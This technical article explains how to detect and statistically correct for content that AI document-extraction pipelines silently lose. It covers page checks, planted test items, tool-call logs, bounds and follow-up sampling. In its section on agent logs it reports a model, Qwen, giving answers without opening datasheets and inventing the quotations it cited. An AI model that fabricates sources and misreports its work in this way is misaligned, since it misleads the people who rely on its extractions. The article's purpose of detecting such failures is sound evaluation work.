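In a document pipeline, the equivalent check is to pick pages from the original files and look for their content in the model's input. This can reveal that page 23 of the pumping-station report, which records valve 7's failure, is missing. Tracing each extracted passage back to its page may reveal invented text, but it can't reveal that page 23 is missing, because no passage came from it.

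Checks of AI pipelines often test only whether the source supports the output. In *ICJ-Graph*, Wannasiwaporn, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) used software to extract citations from documents of the International Court of Justice. They compared a random sample of 250 extracted citations with the text and confirmed 234 (94%, with a 95% interval of 90% to 96%). As they acknowledge, this doesn't measure how many citations the software missed.

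*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes an automatic check on the values that a model extracts from financial documents. The software looks for each value among the words that OCR found on the page. If the value isn't there, it is probably wrong. The check can detect an invented amount, but not an amount that the model left out.

A test from source to record is also limited to the sources on its list. If nobody scanned a logbook, its pages are not in the archive for a tester to select. A separate record, such as a maintenance database that lists every inspection, may reveal the gap. *AS 1105* requires auditors who rely on a company's information to test its completeness or the controls that ensure it. The standard also treats original documents as more reliable than digitised copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over their conversion.

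### Text-quality signals

Software can check the extracted text for signs of damage without needing a correct transcript or a person to read the page.

The simplest check is to count the characters on each page. A page of prose has hundreds or thousands, while a scan without OCR has almost none. Wannasiwaporn and colleagues sent a document to OCR if it averaged fewer than 40 characters per page, which identified 76 scans among 3,989 court documents. This cutoff cannot detect a text layer that has roughly the right number of characters but the wrong ones. A separate page-by-page test of text quality found 43 documents that were garbled throughout and 464 with some bad pages. The character count alone would have found only 13% of the 583 affected documents.

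An average over the whole document can also hide a missing page. If a 40-page report has 39 typed pages of 2,000 characters each and one scanned page that yields no text, the average is 1,950 characters per page. Software therefore needs to test each page's character count. The cutoff needs to be above zero because, as *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found, tools that read only stored text sometimes return fragments from a scan instead of nothing.

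Some developers now run such tests before a model reads anything. The coding agent in *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) must run a program that checks the PDF of a clinical trial protocol. If the text layer is missing or unusable, the agent must work from the page image. Its instructions forbid it to ignore the result just because the text looks plausible, since a broken text layer can produce "well-formed rows full of wrong characters".

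### Error counts and dictionary words

Error messages are a poor measure of extraction quality, as Allison and Herceg of the non-profit MITRE showed in *Methods for Evaluating Text Extraction Toolkits* (2015). They ran two versions of Apache Tika, an open-source extraction tool, on 985,172 files from US government websites. The newer version raised errors on 123 PDFs, down from 644.

They then compared the words in the two outputs, using the Dice coefficient:

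Dice = 2 × shared words / (words in first output + words in second output)

The formula counts each distinct word once. If each output contains five distinct words and the two outputs share four, the coefficient is 8/10, or 0.8. The researchers found 618 PDFs with a coefficient below 0.9 or a difference of more than 100 distinct words. They read a few and found that the newer version had cut some files short and garbled the characters in others. An organisation that tracked only error messages would have recorded the upgrade as an improvement.

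The Tika project later began counting common words in the document's language, a measure that works on a single output. Apache Tika (2018) used it to compare two parsers, PDFBox and pdftotext, on 528,618 PDFs. The totals differed by 0.42%, but on files identified as Urdu from both outputs, PDFBox returned 74% fewer common words. An average over the whole collection would not have shown this, because Urdu made up a tiny part of it.

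The count of common words can also rise when the text gets worse. In one PDF, PDFBox returned "training" about 17,000 times, compared with 230 for the other parser, because PDFBox did not remove duplicate text from the headers. Splitting a word can also raise the count, as when "fachgruppe", German for a specialist group, becomes the two valid words "fach" and "gruppe".

Undamaged text can also have a low share of dictionary words. Kettunen and Pääkkönen (2016), in *How to do lexical quality estimation*, analysed 2.39 billion words that OCR had produced from Finnish newspapers printed between 1851 and 1910. Software for modern Finnish recognised 69% of them. It recognised only 86% of the words in carefully edited 19th-century texts, and 49% in edited texts that were mostly older. An organisation therefore needs to compare its score with the score of clean text of the same kind, because old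 spellings, part numbers and surnames all lower the score even when nothing has been lost.

### OCR confidence

OCR software often reports a confidence score for the text it reads. The pipeline for *SiPaKosa* (2026), a collection of Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali, sets aside pages that score below 0.7 for later review. But the score covers only the text the software returned, so a page can score highly even if layout analysis missed a paragraph.

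Fluent output from vision-language models makes all these signals less useful. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five such models and several traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters on the page, every vision-language model strayed further from the text shown than the traditional systems did. A model that replaces an unusual word with a common one will pass a dictionary check. Gardella and colleagues suggest using the models' probabilities to estimate uncertainty, but leave this to future research.

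### A second extraction

Running a second parser roughly doubles the cost of extraction, but it can reveal losses that the first parser's output doesn't show. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compared the OCR engines Tesseract and Amazon Textract on 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco-industry archives. One engine returned 18% fewer words than the other. One returned nothing for 15,979 pages and the other for 13,833, but only 4,253 pages were empty in both outputs. For about 83% of the pages that either engine left empty, the other engine returned some text, although part of that text may be noise.

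When two outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, but someone has to look at the original page to find out which. On handwritten pages, the two engines shared only 9% of their words, so both may have read the pages badly. The DAISY Consortium found that even the text layer it had chosen as its reference was faulty.

Agreement between engines is better evidence, but accepting only agreed readings leaves gaps. *VERDICT* (2026) tested software that converts drawings of molecules into data. On four sets of real documents, accepting a reading only if at least three engines agreed cut the error rate by a factor of 1.8 to 11.8. It also left 5% to 47.5% of the images without an accepted reading, depending on the set. If the pipeline doesn't record those images as missing, the check itself causes silent loss.

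Agreement worked less well as a measure of general OCR quality. On *OCR-Quality* (2025), a dataset of human-rated outputs, a method based on agreement between models had an F1 score of 48%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o as a judge. The agreement method did better on outputs of middling quality and worse on those with the lowest rating.

Two extraction methods used to check each other should fail for different reasons. On complete PDFs, the amounts of text extracted by Foppiano's two parsers, PyMuPDF and PDFium, differed by less than 2%. On the files cut off at one mebibyte, PyMuPDF extracted no text from 72.4% and PDFium extracted none from 96.8%, so both failed on at least 69% of the files. A third parser would not have helped, since the missing text was no longer in the files. For a faulty text layer, OCR on the page image is a better second method than another program that reads the same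 stored characters.

### Estimating what both methods missed

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate how much content both parsers missed. Suppose one parser finds 180 rows in a set of inspection tables, another finds 150, and 135 rows appear in both outputs.

| | Second parser found the row | Second parser missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First parser found the row | 135 | 45 |
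| First parser missed it | 15 | Unknown |

The second parser found 135 of the first parser's 180 rows, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the rows in the tables, its 150 rows imply a total of 200:

estimated total = 180 × 150 / 135 = 200

Together the parsers found 180 + 150 − 135 = 195 different rows, so the estimate is that both missed five.

This calculation assumes that the second parser is no more likely to miss a row that the first missed than any other row. That assumption often fails because document parsers have trouble with the same pages. Suppose the tables contain 240 rows, and 40 are in faint handwriting that neither parser can read. The counts would still be 180, 150 and 135, and the estimate would still be 200. That estimate implies that five rows were missed by both parsers, but the actual number is 45.

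The estimate is also too low if both parsers can read some of the handwriting. In the next example, each parser finds 90% of the typed rows and 20% of the handwritten ones, and their misses are unrelated within each format.

| | True number of rows | Found by each parser | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 200 | 180 | 162 | 200 |
| Handwritten | 100 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
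| All rows together | 300 | 200 | 166 | 241 |

Estimating the total from all the rows together gives 241, 59 too few. Estimating each format separately and adding the results gives the correct total of 300, although a real estimate based on only four shared rows would be very uncertain. If neither parser can read any handwriting, separate estimates don't help either, because there are no handwritten rows to compare.

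Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the parsers read five of the shared rows slightly differently and the software fails to match them, the overlap falls from 135 to 130 and the estimated total rises to about 208. The estimate is also too high if each parser is good at reading what the other misses. But if both parsers struggle with the same pages and the matching is accurate, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

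### Planted test items

A tester can also add items with known content to an archive and count how many reach the model. If 46 of 50 planted items arrive, the recovery rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 98%. With 200 planted items and the same recovery rate, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 95%.

Planted items have to enter the pipeline the same way real documents do. To test the whole route of a paper inspection report, the tester should print or write the item, scan it and save it with the real reports. A sentence typed straight into the search index tests only retrieval and the steps after it. The tester also needs to keep a list of the planted items and remove their results, so that an invented valve failure doesn't end up in the audit.

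Planted documents need to resemble the material that is hardest to read if that is where the important findings are. In the incident archive, 80 of the 100 serious reports were handwritten, and in one version of the example the parser lost half of all handwritten reports. If all 50 planted documents had been typed, they would all have reached the model, and the check would have detected no loss. With 40 handwritten and 10 typed, about 30 of the 50, or 60%, would have arrived, which matches the share of real serious reports that survived.

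Planted test reports may get through the pipeline more often than real ones even when their format matches. This will happen if people write more hurriedly after a serious incident and the planted reports are written neatly. One solution is to plant real findings that auditors previously confirmed on paper. Their handwriting, layout and position on the page are already realistic, but the collection leaves out any kind of finding that the auditors tended to overlook.

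*DISCO* (2026) used a similar method without planting anything. The researchers searched the text extracted from multi-page documents for the known answers to questions about them. They found 50.5% of the answers in the output of Azure's OCR service, 46.8% in that of Mistral OCR 2 and only 39.1% in that of the newer Mistral OCR 3. But in one test, a model working from Mistral OCR 3's output gave the known answer to 57.9% of the questions, so the search probably missed some information that the model could use. Planted items work best if they contain something distinctive, such as an invented serial number, that a search can identify with certainty.

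### Comparing random pages with the original

The most direct check is to have people compare randomly chosen pages with what the model received. It can reveal almost any kind of loss, including a missing strike-through or an unreadable margin note. Checking 300 pages at two minutes each takes ten hours.

Suppose reviewers compare 300 random pages and find no losses. If the true loss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

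(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the loss rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of pages checked gives nearly the same limit. That limit may be good enough for estimating a failure rate, but in an archive of 40,000 pages it allows for up to about 400 lost pages, which is too many to call the archive complete.

A simple random sample is also a poor test when the losses are concentrated in a few pages. Suppose an archive has 10,000 pages, 100 of them handwritten, and extraction loses half of those. The overall loss rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 300 pages would contain about three handwritten pages and would have a 22% chance of containing no lost pages. In that case, the reviewers would correctly report that the loss rate was below 1%, without learning that half the handwritten pages were missing.

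Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the archive into groups and sampling each one separately. Reviewers could check 250 typed pages and 50 handwritten ones. About 25 of the handwritten pages would be missing, and checking even ten would almost certainly reveal the problem. They could then reweight the results to estimate the overall loss rate. The PCAOB's sampling standard also recommends grouping similar items, because this can reduce the sample size needed, and advises auditors to examine every item for which the risk of relying on a sample is unacceptable.

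One useful way to group images is by type. In *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026), reviewers judged the OCR output acceptable for 95% of clean chat screenshots, 60% of photographs of labels and receipts, and 45% of handwritten or blurry images. They also agreed less often about the handwritten and blurry images, so these may need more than one reviewer.

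Checking a random sample of files can also miss losses that depend on document length. In Foppiano's collection, PDFs of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the files but contained 54% of the text. A random sample of 100 files would include only about five of these PDFs, although they are the most likely to exceed a length limit.

A model can do some of the comparing. In *DOCR-Inspector*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to compare an image of part of a page with the extracted text and list the errors. When judging whether an extraction was good or bad, the model had an F1 score of 96% for text and 86% for tables. Its scores for identifying the type of error were lower, at 80% for text and 62% for tables. Only 39 of the 448 text samples were free of errors, so the test provides little evidence of how many false alarms the model would raise in an archive where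 most pages are fine. The model also examines one cropped region at a time, so it would not check a paragraph that was never cropped.

### Logs of what an agent opened

When an agent chooses which documents to read, the software can record every tool call. An auditor can then compare the pages the agent opened with the pages in the archive.

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a failure that only such a log revealed. Their company, the chipmaker Infineon, uses agents to extract specifications from electronic datasheets. During testing, the model Qwen gave correct values without opening any datasheets and made up the source text it quoted. A setting that forced the model to answer in a fixed format had accidentally prevented it from calling tools. A test that checked only the values would have missed the failure.

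Ye and Lin then built a detector that applies two rules to runs with correct answers. It flags a run if the agent made no calls to read the datasheet, or if it read the datasheet but never used the text search or table tools, which could have served as a second check. To test the detector, they blocked the relevant tools in 50 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and supplied the correct answers. The detector was bound to flag all 50, and did, because the faults removed the calls that the rules look for. The test confirms that the rules work as written but doesn't show whether they detect silent failures in general.

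The detector also raised no false alarms in 207 normal runs. If the runs were independent, this would put the false-alarm rate below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But many runs repeated the same task, and they covered only 25 different specifications. Counting each specification once raises the limit to about 11%. Page sampling has the same problem. If a fault tends to affect a whole file, 300 pages from ten files provide much less evidence than 300 pages from 300 files.

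The rules fail if the agent reads the wrong document. In another 100 runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 could use all their tools, but the tools returned either nothing or text from a different datasheet. The agents declined to answer in 92 runs and gave wrong answers in the other eight. In six of those, they had accurately read the wrong datasheet. The log contained all the expected calls, so neither rule could flag the runs.

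Searching the correct datasheet for the agents' quotations would have helped detect the loss. When the tools served the wrong datasheet, the agents recorded a quotation in 11 runs, and none of the 11 appeared in the correct datasheet. But Infineon's live service raises a flag only if the search itself breaks down, so there is no warning when the search runs normally and doesn't find the quotation.

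A useful log records the tool's name, the file's identity, the page range and the number of characters returned for each call. If an agent opens page 23 of the pumping-station report and receives an empty string, a list of opened pages will show page 23 as read. The character count would reveal the empty page and the file's identity would reveal a wrong file, but the log would not reveal an error in text that looked normal.

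### Files that cannot be read

Every automatic method fails on some files. In legal disputes, review teams commonly put encrypted, corrupt and textless files on an exceptions list and deal with them separately. They may obtain a password, ask for another copy, run OCR or have a person open the file. The label Veritas' software adds to truncated emails serves a similar purpose.

Auditing offers a rule for deciding how much effort an unreadable file deserves. Under *AS 2315*, an auditor who cannot examine a selected item, perhaps because its paperwork is missing, should consider whether the conclusion would change if the item were wrong. The auditor can leave the item unexamined if the conclusion would stay the same, but should look for other evidence if it would change. A finding of no hazards nearly always calls for other evidence, because a single unread report could describe one.

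Under the standard, auditors should also consider why they could not examine the item, including whether the reason suggests fraud. An inspection report may be unreadable because of a bad scan or because someone damaged it to hide a failed test.

### Matching the check to the loss

Several easy checks together detect more losses than any one of them alone, but some losses will show up only when a person looks at the original document.

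| How content is lost | Checks that can detect it | Checks that usually miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A page returns no text | Character count for each page | Count of files opened; list of pages an agent opened |
| A limit cuts off the input | Counts before and after each step; plants placed beyond the limit | Dictionary words; a second parser given the same shortened file |
| A text layer contains the wrong characters | Dictionary words; OCR of the page image | Character count |
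| A vision-language model skips a paragraph | Second extraction by a different method; comparison with the page | Dictionary words; confidence scores |
| A model replaces a reading with a more typical one | Second extraction by a different method; comparison with the page | Character count; dictionary words |
| A parser drops strike-through or colour | Plants that contain crossed-out terms; comparison with the page | Character count; comparison of the words from two parsers |
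| A search leaves out a relevant passage | Plants; comparison of results returned with total matches | Comparison of the extracted text with the page |
| An agent never opens the document | Log of tool calls | Check that the answer is correct |
| An agent reads the wrong document | Search for its quotations in the right document | Log that records only which tools it used |

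## Can a conclusion be corrected for what was lost?

A conclusion can usually be corrected if someone can still read some of the lost material. Otherwise, a reviewer can often calculate how wrong the result might be, but any single corrected figure depends on an assumption about why the material went missing.

Suppose a completeness check on the incident archive shows that 85 of its 1,000 reports produced no text. The model found 60 serious reports among the other 915, a rate of 6.6%. Another 40 serious reports are among the 85 that were lost, so the true rate is 10%, but the reviewer doesn't know that yet.

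### Recovering the lost reports

The best correction is to read all 85 reports by hand. At five minutes each, this takes about seven hours and gives the exact answer. It requires the originals, so an organisation that deletes its scans after extraction cannot do this.

Running the files through a different parser takes less work, but it tends to recover the files that are easiest to read. Suppose a second OCR program reads 50 of the 85 reports, and 15 of those are serious. The remaining 35 include 25 serious ones. If the reviewer assumed that all 85 resembled the 50 recovered, the estimate would be 8.6%, which is still too low. It is safer to add the 50 to the readable reports and treat the other 35 as lost.

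### Reading a random sample

If reading every lost report would take too long, the reviewer can read a random sample of them. Suppose the reviewer draws 30 of the 85 and finds that 14 are serious:

estimated serious reports = 60 + 85 × 14/30 = 99.7

This is a rate of about 10%. The uncertainty comes only from the lost reports, since the model has already classified the others correctly. With p for the serious share of the sample (14/30), the standard error of the estimated number is:

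85 × √(p(1 − p)/29 × (1 − 30/85)) = 6.3 reports

The last factor reduces the error because the sample covers more than a third of the lost reports. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, giving a rate of 8.7% to 11.2%.

The 30 reports in the follow-up sample are worth more than thousands of extra readable ones because they show what the pipeline left out. The National Research Council's *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002) points out that in a survey, an average of the people who responded contains no information from those who didn't. Adding more readable reports would leave the same gap.

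Sampling the lost reports is also efficient, because any error in the sample affects only the 8.5% of the archive that was lost. The share of lost reports that are serious is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, but this changes the overall rate by only 1.2 points. Getting an equally narrow interval from a random sample of the whole archive would require reading about 690 reports.

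Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this method for surveys in 1946. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in which about 53,000 people in two states replied, but the response rates were only 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 people who had not replied, and got answers from more than 90% of them by offering money and a shorter questionnaire. A document reviewer can also shorten the task by checking only whether each report describes a serious incident, instead of extracting every field.

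*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) sets out when the method works for health records. Its example is a study of weight-loss surgery, in which patients with poor results may leave their health plan and disappear from the data. The follow-up can correct for this even if the original data were missing not at random (MNAR), provided that two conditions hold. Among patients with the same recorded features, neither selection for the follow-up nor success in getting the data can depend on the result. Every kind of patient must also have a chance of selection.

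People can refuse a telephone interview, which may bias the follow-up as well. Levis and colleagues note that reading a patient's chart or an image avoids this problem. Reading scanned incident reports avoids it too, but some may be illegible. If the reviewer could read only 25 of the 30 sampled reports and 12 of those were serious, the other five should count as unknown. Depending on how many of the five were serious, the estimate would be between 9.4% and 10.8%, before allowing for sampling error. Replacing them with five more legible reports would bring back the original bias.

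The right sample size depends on the decision. In this archive, reading 10 lost reports would give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, reading 30 would give 1.2, and reading 60 would give 0.6. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) describes how a statistical agency can choose a sample size by simulating plausible answers for people who have not replied and comparing follow-up samples of different sizes. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) reports that, to control costs, the Canadian Social Survey limited telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample in two rounds.

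### Worst-case bounds

If nobody can read any of the lost reports, the reviewer can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, starts by splitting the true average into two parts:

true rate = (rate among readable reports × readable share) + (rate among lost reports × lost share)

The only unknown is the rate among lost reports, which must be between 0 and 1. In the incident archive, this gives:

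- lowest rate = 0.0656 × 0.915 + 0 × 0.085 = 6.0%
- highest rate = 0.0656 × 0.915 + 1 × 0.085 = 14.5%

The two lines differ only in their last term, so the width of the range always equals the lost share, here 8.5 percentage points. Temkit used the same idea to recalculate the AMEL results. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) notes that best-case and worst-case analysis is common in clinical trials.

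If a report needs a single figure but the reviewer has no basis for any assumption, Manski suggests the midpoint, here 10.25%, which limits the largest possible error to half the width of the range. The midpoint is close to the true rate in this archive only by coincidence.

These bounds are very wide when a pipeline loses a lot of its input. If an API parses only 1,000 of the 4,000 inspections in a spreadsheet, and 5% of the parsed inspections failed, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 76%. The bounds are also wider for comparisons. If two sites each lose 8.5% of their reports, the range for the difference between their rates is 17 points wide.

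Partly read reports need separate treatment. Suppose 50 of the reports that the model classified as ordinary are each missing a page that could describe a serious injury. The lower bound stays at 6.0%, but the upper bound rises to 19.5%, because those 50 reports could all be serious too. If the missing pages belonged to reports already classified as serious, neither bound would normally change.

A modest assumption can narrow the range. If the reviewer has good reason to believe that lost reports are at least as likely to be serious as readable ones, the lower bound rises from 6.0% to 6.6%. The gain is small, but a sceptical reader can judge the assumption and remove it. The reviewer must know how many reports are missing to calculate the bounds, and so can't calculate them for a search tool that doesn't give the total number of matches.

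### Reweighting and imputation

Imputation fills in an estimated value for each lost report. Like reweighting, it produces a single figure without anyone reading the lost material, and it relies on the reports being missing at random (MAR). If the parser loses half of the handwritten reports regardless of content, an analyst can assume that 47% of the lost ones are serious, the same rate as in the readable handwritten reports. This gives an overall serious rate of 10%, the same as reweighting by format.

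Both methods need enough readable reports of each kind. If only four of the 170 handwritten reports were readable, each would represent more than 42 handwritten reports, and classifying one of the four differently would change the overall rate by 4.25 percentage points. If none were readable, the analyst would need bounds or a follow-up sample instead.

Some methods combine reweighting with a model that predicts the missing results. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this for cases where selection depends only on recorded features. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that such "doubly robust" methods work under MAR if either the model of what gets lost or the model of the results is correct. They don't protect against MNAR losses.

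When the MAR assumption is in doubt, *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* suggests taking a follow-up sample instead. Mohan and Pearl also mention this as a way to handle losses that no calculation on the existing data can correct.

Multiple imputation can make a wrong answer look certain. An analyst draws each missing value at random from an assumed distribution, repeats this many times and combines the results. Suppose the analyst ignores format and assumes that lost reports are serious as often as readable ones. The resulting 95% interval is about 6.1% to 7.0%. The bounds for the same archive are 6.0% to 14.5%, so the assumption has removed nearly all the uncertainty, and the interval excludes the true rate.

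More repetitions would not help, because Manski shows that the estimate converges on the true average only if the filled-in values have the same average as the missing ones. The repetitions capture the uncertainty within the assumed distribution but not the chance that the assumption is wrong. Rubin, who developed the method, argued that it lets ordinary users apply standard software to incomplete data. He made whoever prepares the data responsible for modelling the missing values correctly. Manski, who calls the method's appeal "the allure of making stuff up", replies that those people rarely have good grounds for such a model.

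A vision-language model that replaces an illegible word with a plausible one is also imputing, but it doesn't mark the word as imputed. The word then looks like evidence from the page, so an analyst may not know to remove it and calculate the bounds instead.

### How serious would the lost reports have to be?

The exact rate often matters less than whether it would change a decision. A sensitivity analysis varies the assumption about the lost material to find out when it would. If q is the share of the lost reports that are serious, the overall rate in the incident archive is:

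overall rate = 6.0% + 8.5% × q

Suppose the company will bring in outside safety inspectors if at least 8% of its reports describe serious incidents. Among the readable reports, the rate is 6.6%, so it would not call them. The overall rate reaches 8% if q = 23.5%, meaning that 20 of the 85 lost reports are serious. The decision would change if lost reports were about 3.6 times as likely to be serious as readable ones.

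| Rate that triggers action | Serious reports needed among the 85 lost |
|---|---|
| 5% | None, because the 60 already found are enough |
| 8% | 20 (24%) |
| 10% | 40 (47%) |
| 12% | 60 (71%) |
| 15% | Impossible, because all 85 would bring the rate to only 14.5% |

With a threshold of 5% or 15%, the company can decide without reading any lost reports. With a threshold of 8%, someone has to judge whether 20 of the 85 lost reports could plausibly be serious. That is plausible if the lost reports are handwritten and almost half of the readable handwritten ones are serious. Levis and colleagues warn that sensitivity analyses may not lead to a concrete conclusion, because they show which assumptions matter but not which are true. The follow-up sample would settle the decision at 8% or 12%, since its interval of 8.7% to 11.2% contains neither threshold. At 10%, the company would need to read more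 reports.

### Correcting a model's scores with human labels

The examples so far assume that the model classifies every readable report correctly. Prediction-powered inference corrects for its mistakes by having people check a small random sample. In its simplest form, it estimates a rate as:

rate according to the model + average of (human label − model's label) in the checked sample

Suppose a less accurate model marks 92 of the 915 readable reports as serious, or 10.1%. People check a random sample of 200 of these reports and find that 13 are serious, whereas the model had marked 20 of the same 200. The average correction is −7/200, or −3.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 6.6%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method and found that intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application it tested.

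The corrected figure of 6.6% is right for the readable reports but not for the whole archive. The method corrected the model's scoring errors, but it did not correct for the 85 lost reports because the model could not score them.

The correction also assumes that the model makes the same average error on checked and unchecked reports. Suppose people check the 200 easiest reports instead of a random sample, and find 13 serious ones where the model had marked 14. The correction is only −0.5 points, and the estimate stays at 9.6%, because the model made most of its mistakes on reports that nobody checked. A similar problem arises if developers adjust the model's instructions using the same reports they later use for the correction. Song and colleagues found that when they trained a prediction model on the data used for the correction, 90% intervals could contain the true value only about half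 the time.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested the method on simulated AI evaluations using evalstats, an open-source statistics package. The simulations compared groups that did not really differ, so a test working as intended would report a difference 5% of the time. Arawjo ran nine statistical tests on thousands of scenarios, 200 times each. The table shows the range across the nine tests.

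| False-positive rate | Random labels | Non-random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with correction | 4.4–5.3% | 4.7–6.3% |
| Worst scenario, with correction | 10–12.5% | 18–59% |
| Average, without correction | 15.3–17.2% | 15.3–17.2% |

Each rate comes from only 200 runs, so chance could explain most of the gap between the average and the worst scenario when labels are random, but not when they are non-random. Arawjo treats non-random labelling as a violation of the method's assumptions, but still considers the corrected tests worthwhile if researchers disclose the violation, because on average they did much better than uncorrected ones. For paired data with non-random labels, Arawjo recommends three tests, but even these had false-positive rates of 18–22% in their worst scenarios.

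An evaluator can't tell from the average whether a particular evaluation is one of the bad cases. Estimating a rate may also be riskier than comparing groups, because a labelling bias that affects two groups equally can cancel out in a comparison. Song and colleagues tested estimates on 46,418 housing records with known prices. When they made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, every method gave biased estimates of how price relates to income and other features, and so did using only the labelled homes.

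Document loss can create the same problem even when people randomly choose which reports to check. A company could train a model to predict seriousness from features it has for all 1,000 reports, such as format and page count. But if people can label only the readable reports, and serious reports are more likely to be lost, the labels still come from a biased sample. The company would need to label a random sample of the lost reports too.

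### When the answer is "not determined"

Bounds work differently for an all-clear than for a rate. Losing 8.5% of the reports leaves a rate uncertain by 8.5 percentage points. But unless the model has already found a hazard, a single unread page that could describe one leaves it unknown whether a hazard exists, and the correct verdict for the unread part is "not determined".

For the pumping station, the review could report "no failed tests on pages 1–22 and 24–40; page 23 not determined". This is more useful than rejecting the whole review, because an engineer would know which page to open. The Veterans Affairs model had no "not determined" option for the ceiling-lift contract, but adding one may not be enough, since three of the four judges tested by Shah and colleagues rarely or never used the option to report a conflict in their evidence. The pipeline's software should therefore assign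 the "not determined" verdict from its own record of missing pages.

A verdict of "not determined" doesn't mean that someone must always read the missing page. That depends on the costs:

read the missing material if chance of an unknown hazard × cost of missing it > cost of reading, including delay

If a missed hazard would cost $500,000 and reading the lost pages would cost $5,000, mostly from delaying the station's restart by a day, reading them is worthwhile when there is more than a 1% chance that they describe a hazard nobody knows about. In the earlier all-clear example, where extraction had a 40% chance of losing the relevant text, that chance was about 9% after a clean report, so reading the pages would avoid an expected loss of about $45,000. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $500, and the station could reasonably restart without reading them. The report should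 still be marked "not determined", because accepting the risk doesn't rule out a hazard.

If every blank reverse side of a scanned sheet produces such a verdict, staff will waste time opening empty pages and may start to ignore the warning. Software can reduce false alarms by checking the image for ink before it flags a page. The threshold should be low enough to catch faint text, because the record of valve 7's failure was a faint carbon copy.

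The organisation also has to decide what happens while a question is open. It can keep a contract under review running until someone reads the file, but it may need to keep a station closed if a valve there might fail under pressure. Without a deadline, "not determined" could reward poor records, since a contractor might prefer an illegible test result to a failed one. One remedy is to treat a test as failed if the contractor doesn't supply a readable result by a set date.

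### What a report should state

A loss statement gives readers the numbers they need to judge a conclusion. Arawjo's checklist for AI evaluations offers a partial model, because it asks researchers to report how they chose items for human labelling and to disclose any departure from random selection. For a document review, the statement also needs to account for every item that should have been in the archive. In the incident archive, it could look like this:

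| What to state | Incident archive |
|---|---|
| Items expected, and the source of that number | 1,000 incidents in the maintenance database |
| Items received | 1,000 report files |
| Items read in full | 915 by the model and 30 by a person |
| Items read in part | None |
| Items lost in extraction, and why | 85 handwritten reports that produced no text |
| Follow-up | 30 of the 85 drawn at random; 14 were serious |
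| Rule for items still unread | 55 counted as unknown; the estimate assumes they resemble the 30 sampled |
| Rate among the reports the model read | 6.6% (60 of 915) |
| Corrected estimate | 10.0%, with a 95% interval of 8.7% to 11.2% |
| Bounds with no assumption about unread items | 7.4% to 12.9% |

The bounds are narrower than before because the reviewer now knows of 74 serious reports and has only 55 left unread. The reason for each loss helps readers judge whether the missing reports are likely to differ from the others. Readers who prefer a different threshold or have less faith in the sample can repeat the calculation from the raw counts.
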